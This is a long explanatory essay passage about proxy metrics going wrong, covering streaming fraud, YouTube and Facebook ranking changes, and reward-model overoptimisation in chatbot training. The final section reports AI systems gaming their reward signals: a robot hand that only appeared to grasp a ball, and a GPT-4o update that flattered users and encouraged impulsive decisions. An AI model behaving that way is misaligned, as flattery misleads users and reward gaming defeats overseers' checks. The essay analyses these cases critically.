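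Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on any artist, which prosecutors and the industry disputed. The lawyers were probably right about individual artists. Streaming revenue totaled roughly $111 billion from 2017 to 2024, according to figures in the *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body. Smith's $8 million is about 0.007% of that, so an artist who should have earned $10,000 lost less than a dollar. But he still took $8 million, and the losses would no longer be trivial if thousands of people did the same.

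Nobody knows what share of music plays are manipulated. *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, published by IMPALA, a European association of independent labels, cites an estimate of about 10%. The estimate comes from Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection, and IMPALA calls it uncertain, partly because streaming services define manipulation differently and can measure only what they detect. IMPALA also puts the cost to the industry at $2 billion a year, close to a tenth of current streaming revenue, but a fake play costs artists money only if the service fails to catch it before paying out.

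Streaming services look for patterns that real listeners rarely produce. IMPALA describes a playlist on which nobody played a certain song for less than 30 seconds and hardly anyone played it to the end. Other warning signs include a sudden spike from a country where the artist has no audience, or thousands of plays from a handful of accounts. None of them proves fraud, since a song that becomes popular on TikTok also produces a spike. Fraudsters also mix other people's songs into their automated playlists to hide the fraud, so a service that punishes every suspicious track will sometimes punish an innocent musician.

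### AI-generated music on Deezer

Smith needed a company to make his songs, but music generators now let anyone produce a song in seconds at almost no cost. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and nearly 90,000 a day in June 2026, according to *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). On peak days that June, they made up more than half of new uploads. AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent.

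| What is counted | Share that is fully AI-generated |
|---|---|
| New uploads, on peak days in June 2026 | more than 50% |
| Plays | 1 to 3% |
| Plays that are AI-generated and not fraudulent, if 85% of AI plays are fraudulent | 0.15 to 0.45% |

The last row is a rough calculation because it combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a share of plays from 2026, but it shows how far apart uploads, plays and real demand can be. Uploads reflect how cheap it is to make music, and would rise even if nobody listened. Plays include listening by both people and programs. Somebody who saw only the number of uploads might think that AI had taken over half of music, but very few people choose to listen to it on Deezer.

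The gap between uploads and plays exaggerates how little people want AI music, though. The upload figure covers one day's new tracks, while the plays cover everything on the service, including sixty years of hits. New music by unknown human musicians would also have a much smaller share of plays than of uploads. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says reduces listening, so their low share of plays is weak evidence that people dislike them.

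Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate, which found that interest in AI music was falling, about a third of people were indifferent to it, and there was no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. So demand is probably low, though not necessarily as low as Deezer's figures suggest.

Deezer's figures also suggest that most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI-generated music. The company found that 8% of all plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of plays that year and 85% of those were fake, those fake plays would make up only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points, so at least two-thirds of the fake plays must have gone to other recordings.

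### What people think is in their playlists

In November 2026 Deezer published a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 9,000 people in eight countries. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 74% of the streaming users didn't think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in 57% of them.

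The comparison makes it likely that many people have AI music without realising it, but it can't show how many, or how much of it they play. If the two groups were alike, the share would be at least 31% of listeners, because no more than 26% suspect that they have any. But the survey covered streaming users in general, while the playlists belonged to people who had just switched to a company that advertises its stand against AI music. A single track was also enough to count, and someone who has saved a thousand songs could easily have one.

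Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it has sold its detection software to other companies since January 2026, and alarming figures help promote it. The company says the software is 99.8% accurate and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human recordings. *Billboard* uses the software to identify AI songs on its charts, which is some sign that others trust it.

If a woman unknowingly saves an AI song and plays it every morning, her plays are real demand, unlike a fake listener's. In an earlier Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human recording. Someone guessing at random on each song would get all three right one time in eight, so people seem to have done worse than chance, perhaps because the songs were misleading or because some people gave no answer. But many listeners care how a song was made. In the 2026 survey, 72% of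 streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music. If the woman would stop playing the song once she found out it was AI-generated, her plays overstate how much she values it on reflection.

### Rules for charts, distributors and royalties

The industry's new chart rules cover both fake plays and AI music. On 29 July 2026 the three largest record companies and several smaller ones proposed criteria for recordings made with generative AI, and the next day IFPI (2026) began applying them to the official charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is asking chart compilers in more than twenty other countries, including Germany, France and Australia, to adopt them, but its list doesn't include the main American or British charts.

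A recording is ineligible if there is reason to believe that it fails any of six conditions:

- the AI service is lawful and properly authorised;
- the recording is "substantially human made";
- it raises no concerns about manipulation;
- it complies with copyright and other laws;
- its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms;
- listeners can see that it used AI, where the law or industry standards require this.

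Only the condition on manipulation is about whether the plays are real. The others could exclude a song that millions of people had chosen to hear. IFPI defends this by saying that charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as tracking sales. That is a reasonable purpose, and 60% of people in Deezer's survey agreed that fully AI-generated tracks should stay out of the main charts. But such a rule makes a chart partly an award and a less complete record of what people listen to. The companies behind the rule also have an interest in it, since they own human recordings that compete with AI songs and license their catalogues to some of the AI services that would count as authorised.

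Streaming services have acted separately. Deezer removes the fraudulent plays it detects, on any kind of music, before it divides the royalty pool. In July 2026 it announced that it would also take down AI tracks that people use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations mainly affects what real listeners come across, and does little to stop fraud because a bot plays the song its owner has chosen. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* reports that TIDAL has decided to pay no royalties on tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated, even if their listeners are real. Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to declare AI content, which is unlikely to catch anyone who lies.

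The Streaming Integrity Initiative, which IFPI launched in September 2026, tries to stop fraud at upload. Participating distributors have promised to verify who is uploading, check recordings before release, investigate suspicious spikes, share information about offenders where the law allows, and keep their detection systems up to date (Houghton, 2026, *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*). The signatories include all three major record companies, as well as distributors such as CD Baby and Ditto Music.

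Smith's case shows why sharing information matters. In October 2018 one distributor told him that it had received several abuse reports and planned to remove his music. By March 2019 he was using another distributor, which heard from a streaming service that he was suspected of fraud, and he again denied everything. If the two distributors had shared what they knew, his denials would have been harder to believe. But neither TuneCore nor DistroKid, which handles an estimated 30 to 40% of new music uploads worldwide, had signed the initiative when it launched. Some of the companies that didn't sign belong to an older group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, so they may still be doing something about fraud. A fraudster who loses his account with one of the signatories can still try a distributor outside the agreement.

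## Attempts to replace a failing measure

Removing fake plays makes a count accurate, but real people also click on things they don't value. A platform with that problem has to change what it counts. YouTube and Facebook have each done this several times, and their announcements and leaked documents show what staff hoped each new measure would fix and what went wrong afterwards.

### From clicks to watch time

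In its early years, YouTube promoted the videos with the most views. By 2011, according to YouTube's own history of its recommendations, staff had realised that people who clicked on a video often didn't watch it. The example given is a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match, who keeps clicking on thumbnails that appear to show the match and finding videos of somebody in a bedroom talking about it. Each of these clicks counts as a view, so if views measure how well YouTube serves people, a fan who finds the match on the sixth try appears six times as well served as one who finds it on the first.

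In October 2012 YouTube announced that its search results would favour videos that keep people watching, following a similar change to suggested videos in March. Search had previously relied mainly on views and likes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). In a message to video makers that year, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded ways of attracting clicks, such as showing cleavage in thumbnails. The new system estimated how much a video added to the viewing session, including what the person watched afterwards. Some makers, guessing at the formula, had already begun to shorten their videos so that people would finish them, and others to lengthen theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work.

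Views on YouTube immediately fell by 20%, while viewing time rose. Longer sessions leave more room for advertising, so YouTube sacrificed less than the fall in views suggests, and it told video makers to expect more chances to earn revenue.

Measuring watch time dealt with misleading thumbnails, because a viewer who leaves after ten seconds adds only ten seconds to the total. But YouTube also inferred that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, which doesn't follow. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions can double in length while users gain nothing. The employee who wrote YouTube's history seems to agree, and recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

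Critics also blamed watch time for spreading falsehoods. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, reports an argument from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. Chaslot thinks the measure favoured conspiracy theories because people who believe that the rest of the media is lying will watch more YouTube. From 84,695 videos collected in one week, he found that YouTube was recommending a video by the Russian state broadcaster RT from an unusually large number of channels, but this doesn't show that watch time was the cause.

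YouTube replies that it has seen no evidence that such content is more engaging on average. It adds that when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The averages don't fully answer Chaslot, since a video could bore most people and still keep a few watching for hours. The rise in watch time is better evidence, because it suggests that some sensational videos had ranked too high even by YouTube's own measure.

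### Time that viewers call valuable

YouTube later added a measure it calls valued watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time only if they give it four or five. This is meant to exclude viewing that people regret.

The definition still favors longer videos. Suppose 40% of viewers would give a 20-minute video at least four stars, and 80% would do so for an 8-minute video. If everyone watches to the end, the long video averages 8 valued minutes per viewer and the short one 6.4. The long video's lead is much smaller than under plain watch time. YouTube combines several signals, so its actual ranking might put the short video first.

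Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a video is true. YouTube points out that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore overrides its other signals. Human evaluators judge the quality of videos, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. Relying on evaluators puts an outsider's judgement above the viewer's, which is easier to defend for medical advice than for comedy.

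The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, despite what the company says about satisfaction. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on how much weight YouTube gives each signal.

### Facebook and the curiosity gap

Facebook first targeted teasing headlines, which it had been showing to more people because they got more clicks. In a survey it reported, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article (El-Arini and Tang, *News Feed FYI*, August 2014).

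Facebook added two checks. If readers came straight back after clicking a link, the company took this as a sign that they had found nothing worthwhile. It drew the same conclusion if many people clicked but few then liked or commented on the story.

These checks catch the worst clickbait, but they also penalize some useful articles. A reader checking whether a school is closed tomorrow needs ten seconds and has nothing to discuss. Articles that provoke arguments, however, score well on both checks. Publishers also kept finding ways around the rules. In August 2016 Facebook announced another change aimed at clickbait, which Fortune (2016) described as very similar to the one two years earlier.

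### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Facebook made a much larger change. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research had found passive viewing to be worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected time on the site to fall. Earlier feed changes had apparently already reduced it, and at the end of January Fortune (2018) reported a drop of roughly 5%.

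Facebook had another reason, which it publicized less. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017. Users were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that these users might eventually leave.

The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

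| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations scored 30 points. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had about five or more different words. It then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

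If interactions between friends count in full, a holiday photograph that 100 friends like earns 100 points. A political post earns 120 if four friends each reply with a sentence insulting its author.

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to research these weights before choosing them. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who had responded than about how. Staff also looked at experiments that measured how many more posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which isn't the same as what they found meaningful.

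Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noted that the surveys apparently didn't ask about the content of posts or comments. That seems to be the main flaw, because a formula that counts words and friendships can't distinguish comforting comments from abusive ones. The 2018 change reduced the reward for videos that people watched without commenting but increased it for posts that made them argue.

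### What Facebook's researchers found

The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Comments fell more slowly, and more people used the site each day in most tests. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, but Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the News Feed rose. The two reports may be describing different measures or periods.

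But in the summer of 2018, repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's recent successes was a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed. Its posts about animals and self-care did much worse.

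Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. However, a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and upsetting news attracts both clicks and angry comments.

Political parties told Facebook they had also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have an incentive to blame Facebook for their own negativity, but they were admitting to something unflattering, and their accounts fit what Peretti described.

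Facebook's spokesman replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. That is true, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded people for making those divisions worse.

### Repairs to the formula

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term they called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Posts that spread through long chains of reshares were more likely to be false or violent. In early tests, weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

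Staff then proposed applying it more widely. One internal Facebook post argued for covering all content in countries at risk of violence, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them there. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader change but not to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore using the faulty measure to decide whether to launch its own fix. If angry arguments were inflating the score, any fix that worked was likely to lower it.

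Facebook also adjusted the points it gave to reactions. According to Nieman Lab, it had valued emoji reactions at five times a like because they showed that a post had made a greater emotional impression. But that impression could be anger, and in Myanmar people took a laughing face on a serious post as an insult. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it said it would soon reduce it to zero. Staff had considered 0.5, and consulted the communications department about which number would be easier to defend in public. The change removed the reward for angry reactions, but readers could still write angry comments.

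In August 2021, three years after its own surveys first showed a problem, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By early 2019 its ranking team had also concluded that the measure no longer increased the number of visits.

### Ranking by predicted answers

Facebook had meanwhile begun asking people more directly what they valued. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes surveys that asked users about their closest friends and which links were worth their time. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) adds that people were increasingly complaining of too much politics. People mostly answer a survey after their first reaction has passed, so their answers should be less impulsive than their clicks.

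Nobody will answer a survey about every post, so platforms have to generalise from a few answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how this works for Facebook's short videos:

1. The app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Staff give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, and reduce each answer to a yes or a no.
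3. They train a small model to predict the answer. Its inputs include the main system's existing predictions, such as whether the person will like or share the video.
4. The model estimates the chance of a yes for videos that nobody has asked the viewer about. Likely matches move up the ranking and likely mismatches move down.

The new model predicted answers better than the rule Meta had used before.

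| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that viewers said yes to about 39% of the videos. Always predicting no would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, which beats the old rule but would be no use for choosing videos. The survey model is clearly better than always predicting no, but more than a third of the videos it picks as matches are not matches.

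A predicted answer is a proxy for a real answer, which is itself a proxy for value, and either step can go wrong separately. The question is about interests, so a man trying to give up gambling videos may truthfully say that they match his. The people who answer may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting can't correct. The model also relies on predictions of engagement, so it can repeat their mistakes. If the main system makes the same predictions for two videos but one leaves people feeling cheated, the small model may be unable to tell them apart. Ranking then selects the videos with the highest predictions, which are high partly because the model has overestimated them.

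Fresh surveys limit how much video makers can gain by fooling the model that predicts viewers' ratings. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions. If video makers learned to fool the model, real ratings would fall below predicted ones, and staff could retrain it. But the comparison can't show whether the survey asks the wrong question, because the new answers are to the same question.

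Meta tested its system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are users' actual answers, so this is decent evidence that people saw more of what interested them. Meta didn't have to give up any engagement, which may explain why it was happy to adopt the system. The decision is harder when survey answers and engagement conflict, as they did for political tweets in the Twitter audit.

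### A feed with fewer extreme voices

Researchers outside the companies have rarely been able to test a new ranking on a working platform. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets anyone build a feed for it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment there, led by William Brady, with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans. For the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds:

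- an engagement feed, which imitated those of the large platforms;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which played down toxic posts and people who post constantly, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did, though the university reports no such gain beforehand.

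This counts against the idea that people need toxic posts to enjoy themselves. It is weaker evidence for the new design in particular, because the chronological feed also gave people a good experience with less contentious content. The design made several changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped. Bluesky's users lean left and had chosen a small network, and they might enjoy a calmer feed more than people elsewhere would. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared over the two months, so a platform that switched might lose little activity, but the experiment didn't address advertising revenue.

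### Why the sleep reminders backfired

Luo studied a campaign in which a Chinese short-video platform kept its existing measure but added reminders to sleep. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, its software raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The software stopped promoting the clips once a user had received one, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received that day.

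According to Luo, if the software rarely shows a user celebrity videos, it collects little evidence of whether she likes them, so it doesn't show her more. The campaign broke this circle because some users responded well to a friendly actor at two in the morning. The software treated this like any other sign of interest, since it had no information that the clip was meant to make them leave.

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, long after the extra ranking points had gone. The software also kept recommending a larger share of games, anime and sport videos, and a smaller share of videos on books and current affairs. People didn't change how much they watched live broadcasts, which a separate system handles. This makes it less likely that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

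Some details fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos gained a smaller share of recommendations than games did, although the campaign had promoted celebrities. Luo also expected the software to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. People who stay up later may also watch more games and anime, in which case the change in viewing hours could explain the change in the mix of videos. The random assignment is convincing evidence for the increase in use, but the reason for the increase is less certain.

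The campaign's designers had changed what the software showed but not what it was optimized for. To help people sleep, a platform would have had to count late-night viewing as a negative in its ranking formula, at least for users who said they wanted to stop.

### What the general remedies assume

Neth considers several ways to avoid proxy failure and finds problems with all of them. The platforms' history shows how serious some of these problems can be.

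One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works. At each moment, the proxy covers the features where an extra unit of resources would add the most and the least value, so resources move from where they add least to where they add most. In the television example, a network with four units of immediate pull and two of lasting worth would gain four times as much by spending its next bit of money on lasting worth as on immediate pull. If the network keeps adjusting, it arrives at the best schedule.

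But to make that calculation, the network has to measure lasting worth and how much it contributes to true value. A network that could do this wouldn't have needed ratings as a proxy. The proof also requires the features outside the proxy to stay constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. Neth still thinks the general idea is right, and YouTube's move to watch time supports him, because the company could see without a theory of value that the tennis fan was wasting his time.

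Frequent changes also hurt honest makers. The news site Topix, whose main source of visitors was Facebook, lost 53% of its total traffic in the first half of 2018, and publishers told Hagey and Horwitz that they could no longer rely on Facebook. On the other hand, frequent changes make tricks less attractive, because someone who has spent a year perfecting a trick loses that work when the formula changes.

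Using several measures helps if their errors differ. In the earlier example, luck varies as much as value, so a title three units above average on the count is expected to be only 1.5 above average in value. If the three-unit score is instead the average of four such measures with independent errors, the expected figure rises to 2.4. If all four have the same error, it stays at 1.5. Facebook's 2018 formula combined likes, emoji, comments, messages and reshares, but a heated argument raises most of these together. Adding a survey would probably have helped more than adding another kind of click. Neth points out that even a large set of measures can leave something out.

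Thomas recommends looking at many measures without combining them into a single score. A feed can't do this when ranking posts, but its managers can when they decide whether to keep a new ranking, for instance by rejecting any change that lowers survey ratings, however much it raises engagement.

A company can also pursue the proxy less hard. The network that starts with three units of each quality gets almost all the possible benefit from its first small step towards higher ratings, and loses only if it continues. Facebook did this when it gave comments on political posts less weight. The approach relies on the proxy and the goal rising together at first, which they may not do. The company also loses engagement, which a rival might pick up.

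Neth's most modest suggestion is to pursue a proxy until things get worse and then stop. This requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling, not how much of it there is. Even that can be hard to know, because harm may be slow to appear or have another cause. When users told Facebook in summer 2018 that their feeds had deteriorated, for example, they had just spent months reading about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. A company can separate the effect of a new ranking from the effect of such news by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking and surveying everyone. The comparison will still miss changes in what people write, since both groups see posts by people who have adapted to the new ranking.

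Neth also mentions that institutions may have reasons to keep using a proxy after it has failed, though the model does not include them. Such reasons seem to have been the bigger obstacle at Facebook. Its researchers noticed the problem within months, and management knew about it, but the main repairs took two or three years.

### What leaving can correct

A company that loses money when subscribers cancel has a financial reason to fix its measures. But cancellations are a slow signal and reflect the whole service at once. Suppose 2% of subscribers normally cancel each month and a worse ranking raises this to 2.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-month test, the company would need about 315,000 people in each group. A test of clicks could give a clear answer in days, so a hurried manager will tend to trust the clicks. Over a year, the company would lose roughly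 1% of its subscribers to the extra cancellations, with no way to tell from the cancellations alone that the ranking was the cause.

Companies that run free platforms also worry about losing users. In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee warned that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The company responded to that threat by looking for whatever would keep people interacting, but a measure chosen for that purpose can make them angrier. Competition also does little to help a student who wants to leave Instagram but can't persuade her friends to leave with her.

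Some users stay and try to change the recommendations instead. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. In the paper's model, a large group can help a minority with unusual tastes by engaging with items that the software would otherwise overlook. This protest adds to engagement, so a platform that sells advertising may profit from it.

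### Courts and regulators

Governments have mostly targeted the design of the apps. Dozens of American states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of building features that keep children hooked. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke EU law, citing features including autoplay, endless scrolling and its recommender system. The following month a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. That verdict doesn't decide the thousands of similar claims. Rules about particular features also leave companies many other design choices, since a platform that has to switch off autoplay can still rank its videos by watch time.

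## Machine learning systems trained on proxies for approval

Chatbot developers have the same problem as YouTube and Facebook. They can't observe what an answer is worth to the person who asked, so they collect people's judgements of which answers are better. They turn these judgements into a score and train the chatbot to raise it.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Training on human judgements usually comes next:

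1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training software then adjusts the chatbot so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The second step usually assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is

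1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Developers need the reward model because the chatbot writes far more answers during training than anyone could read. The reward model does much the same job as the model Meta uses to predict survey answers about short videos, and it can fail in the same two ways. Its predictions of the ratings may be wrong, and so may the ratings themselves.

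In media terms, the raters are the audience, the score is the audience figure and the chatbot is the producer. The developer is the regulator, like a network deciding which programmes to renew. Unlike most audiences, though, raters often judge answers to other people's questions. A rater with three minutes to compare two explanations of a tax rule may well pick the one that sounds more confident.

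### When a rising score stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation pushes a reward model's score higher. Their models were small by current standards, but later research still builds on the experiment.

Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

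They tried reinforcement learning, the third step above, and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the score being optimised kept rising.

For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

*d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values, the formula gives these results:

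| Answers to choose from | Distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and takes thousands of times as much computation. The formula, derived from results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

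Luck alone can't explain the fall because, as with record charts, normally distributed errors would only make true quality rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model has learned from. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model would learn that length is good, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments.

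One remedy is to pause training periodically, collect new comparisons of the latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* such rounds adds β × *d* × log *k* to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which they did not test.

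The experiment also covers only one of the two weak points. It shows how a score diverges from judgements, but it treats the gold model's judgements as correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 as the judge and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

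Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the distance the chatbot may move from its starting point (the square of *d* above). The best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, so further optimisation does not help and may do harm. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the results.

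More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The gold model again stands in for people, so this limit applies when the judgements are sound.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

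OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

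A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training then pushes towards flattery, even though most of the weight is still on the signal that favours the candid answer.

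These numbers are invented. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't shown that the thumbs signal was the main cause. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had no test for it in its release process. The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

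That trial was a weak check on the new signal because it relied partly on the same information. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged fixes to its ranking by the same flawed measure it was trying to correct.

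OpenAI said in its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant but feel differently after putting their savings into it, when they are no longer rating the response. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

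OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for flattery, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to give more weight to expert testers when their judgement conflicts with the metrics and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes are sensible, but a test for flattery may miss the next unwanted habit that users reward.

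### Training models to win an audience

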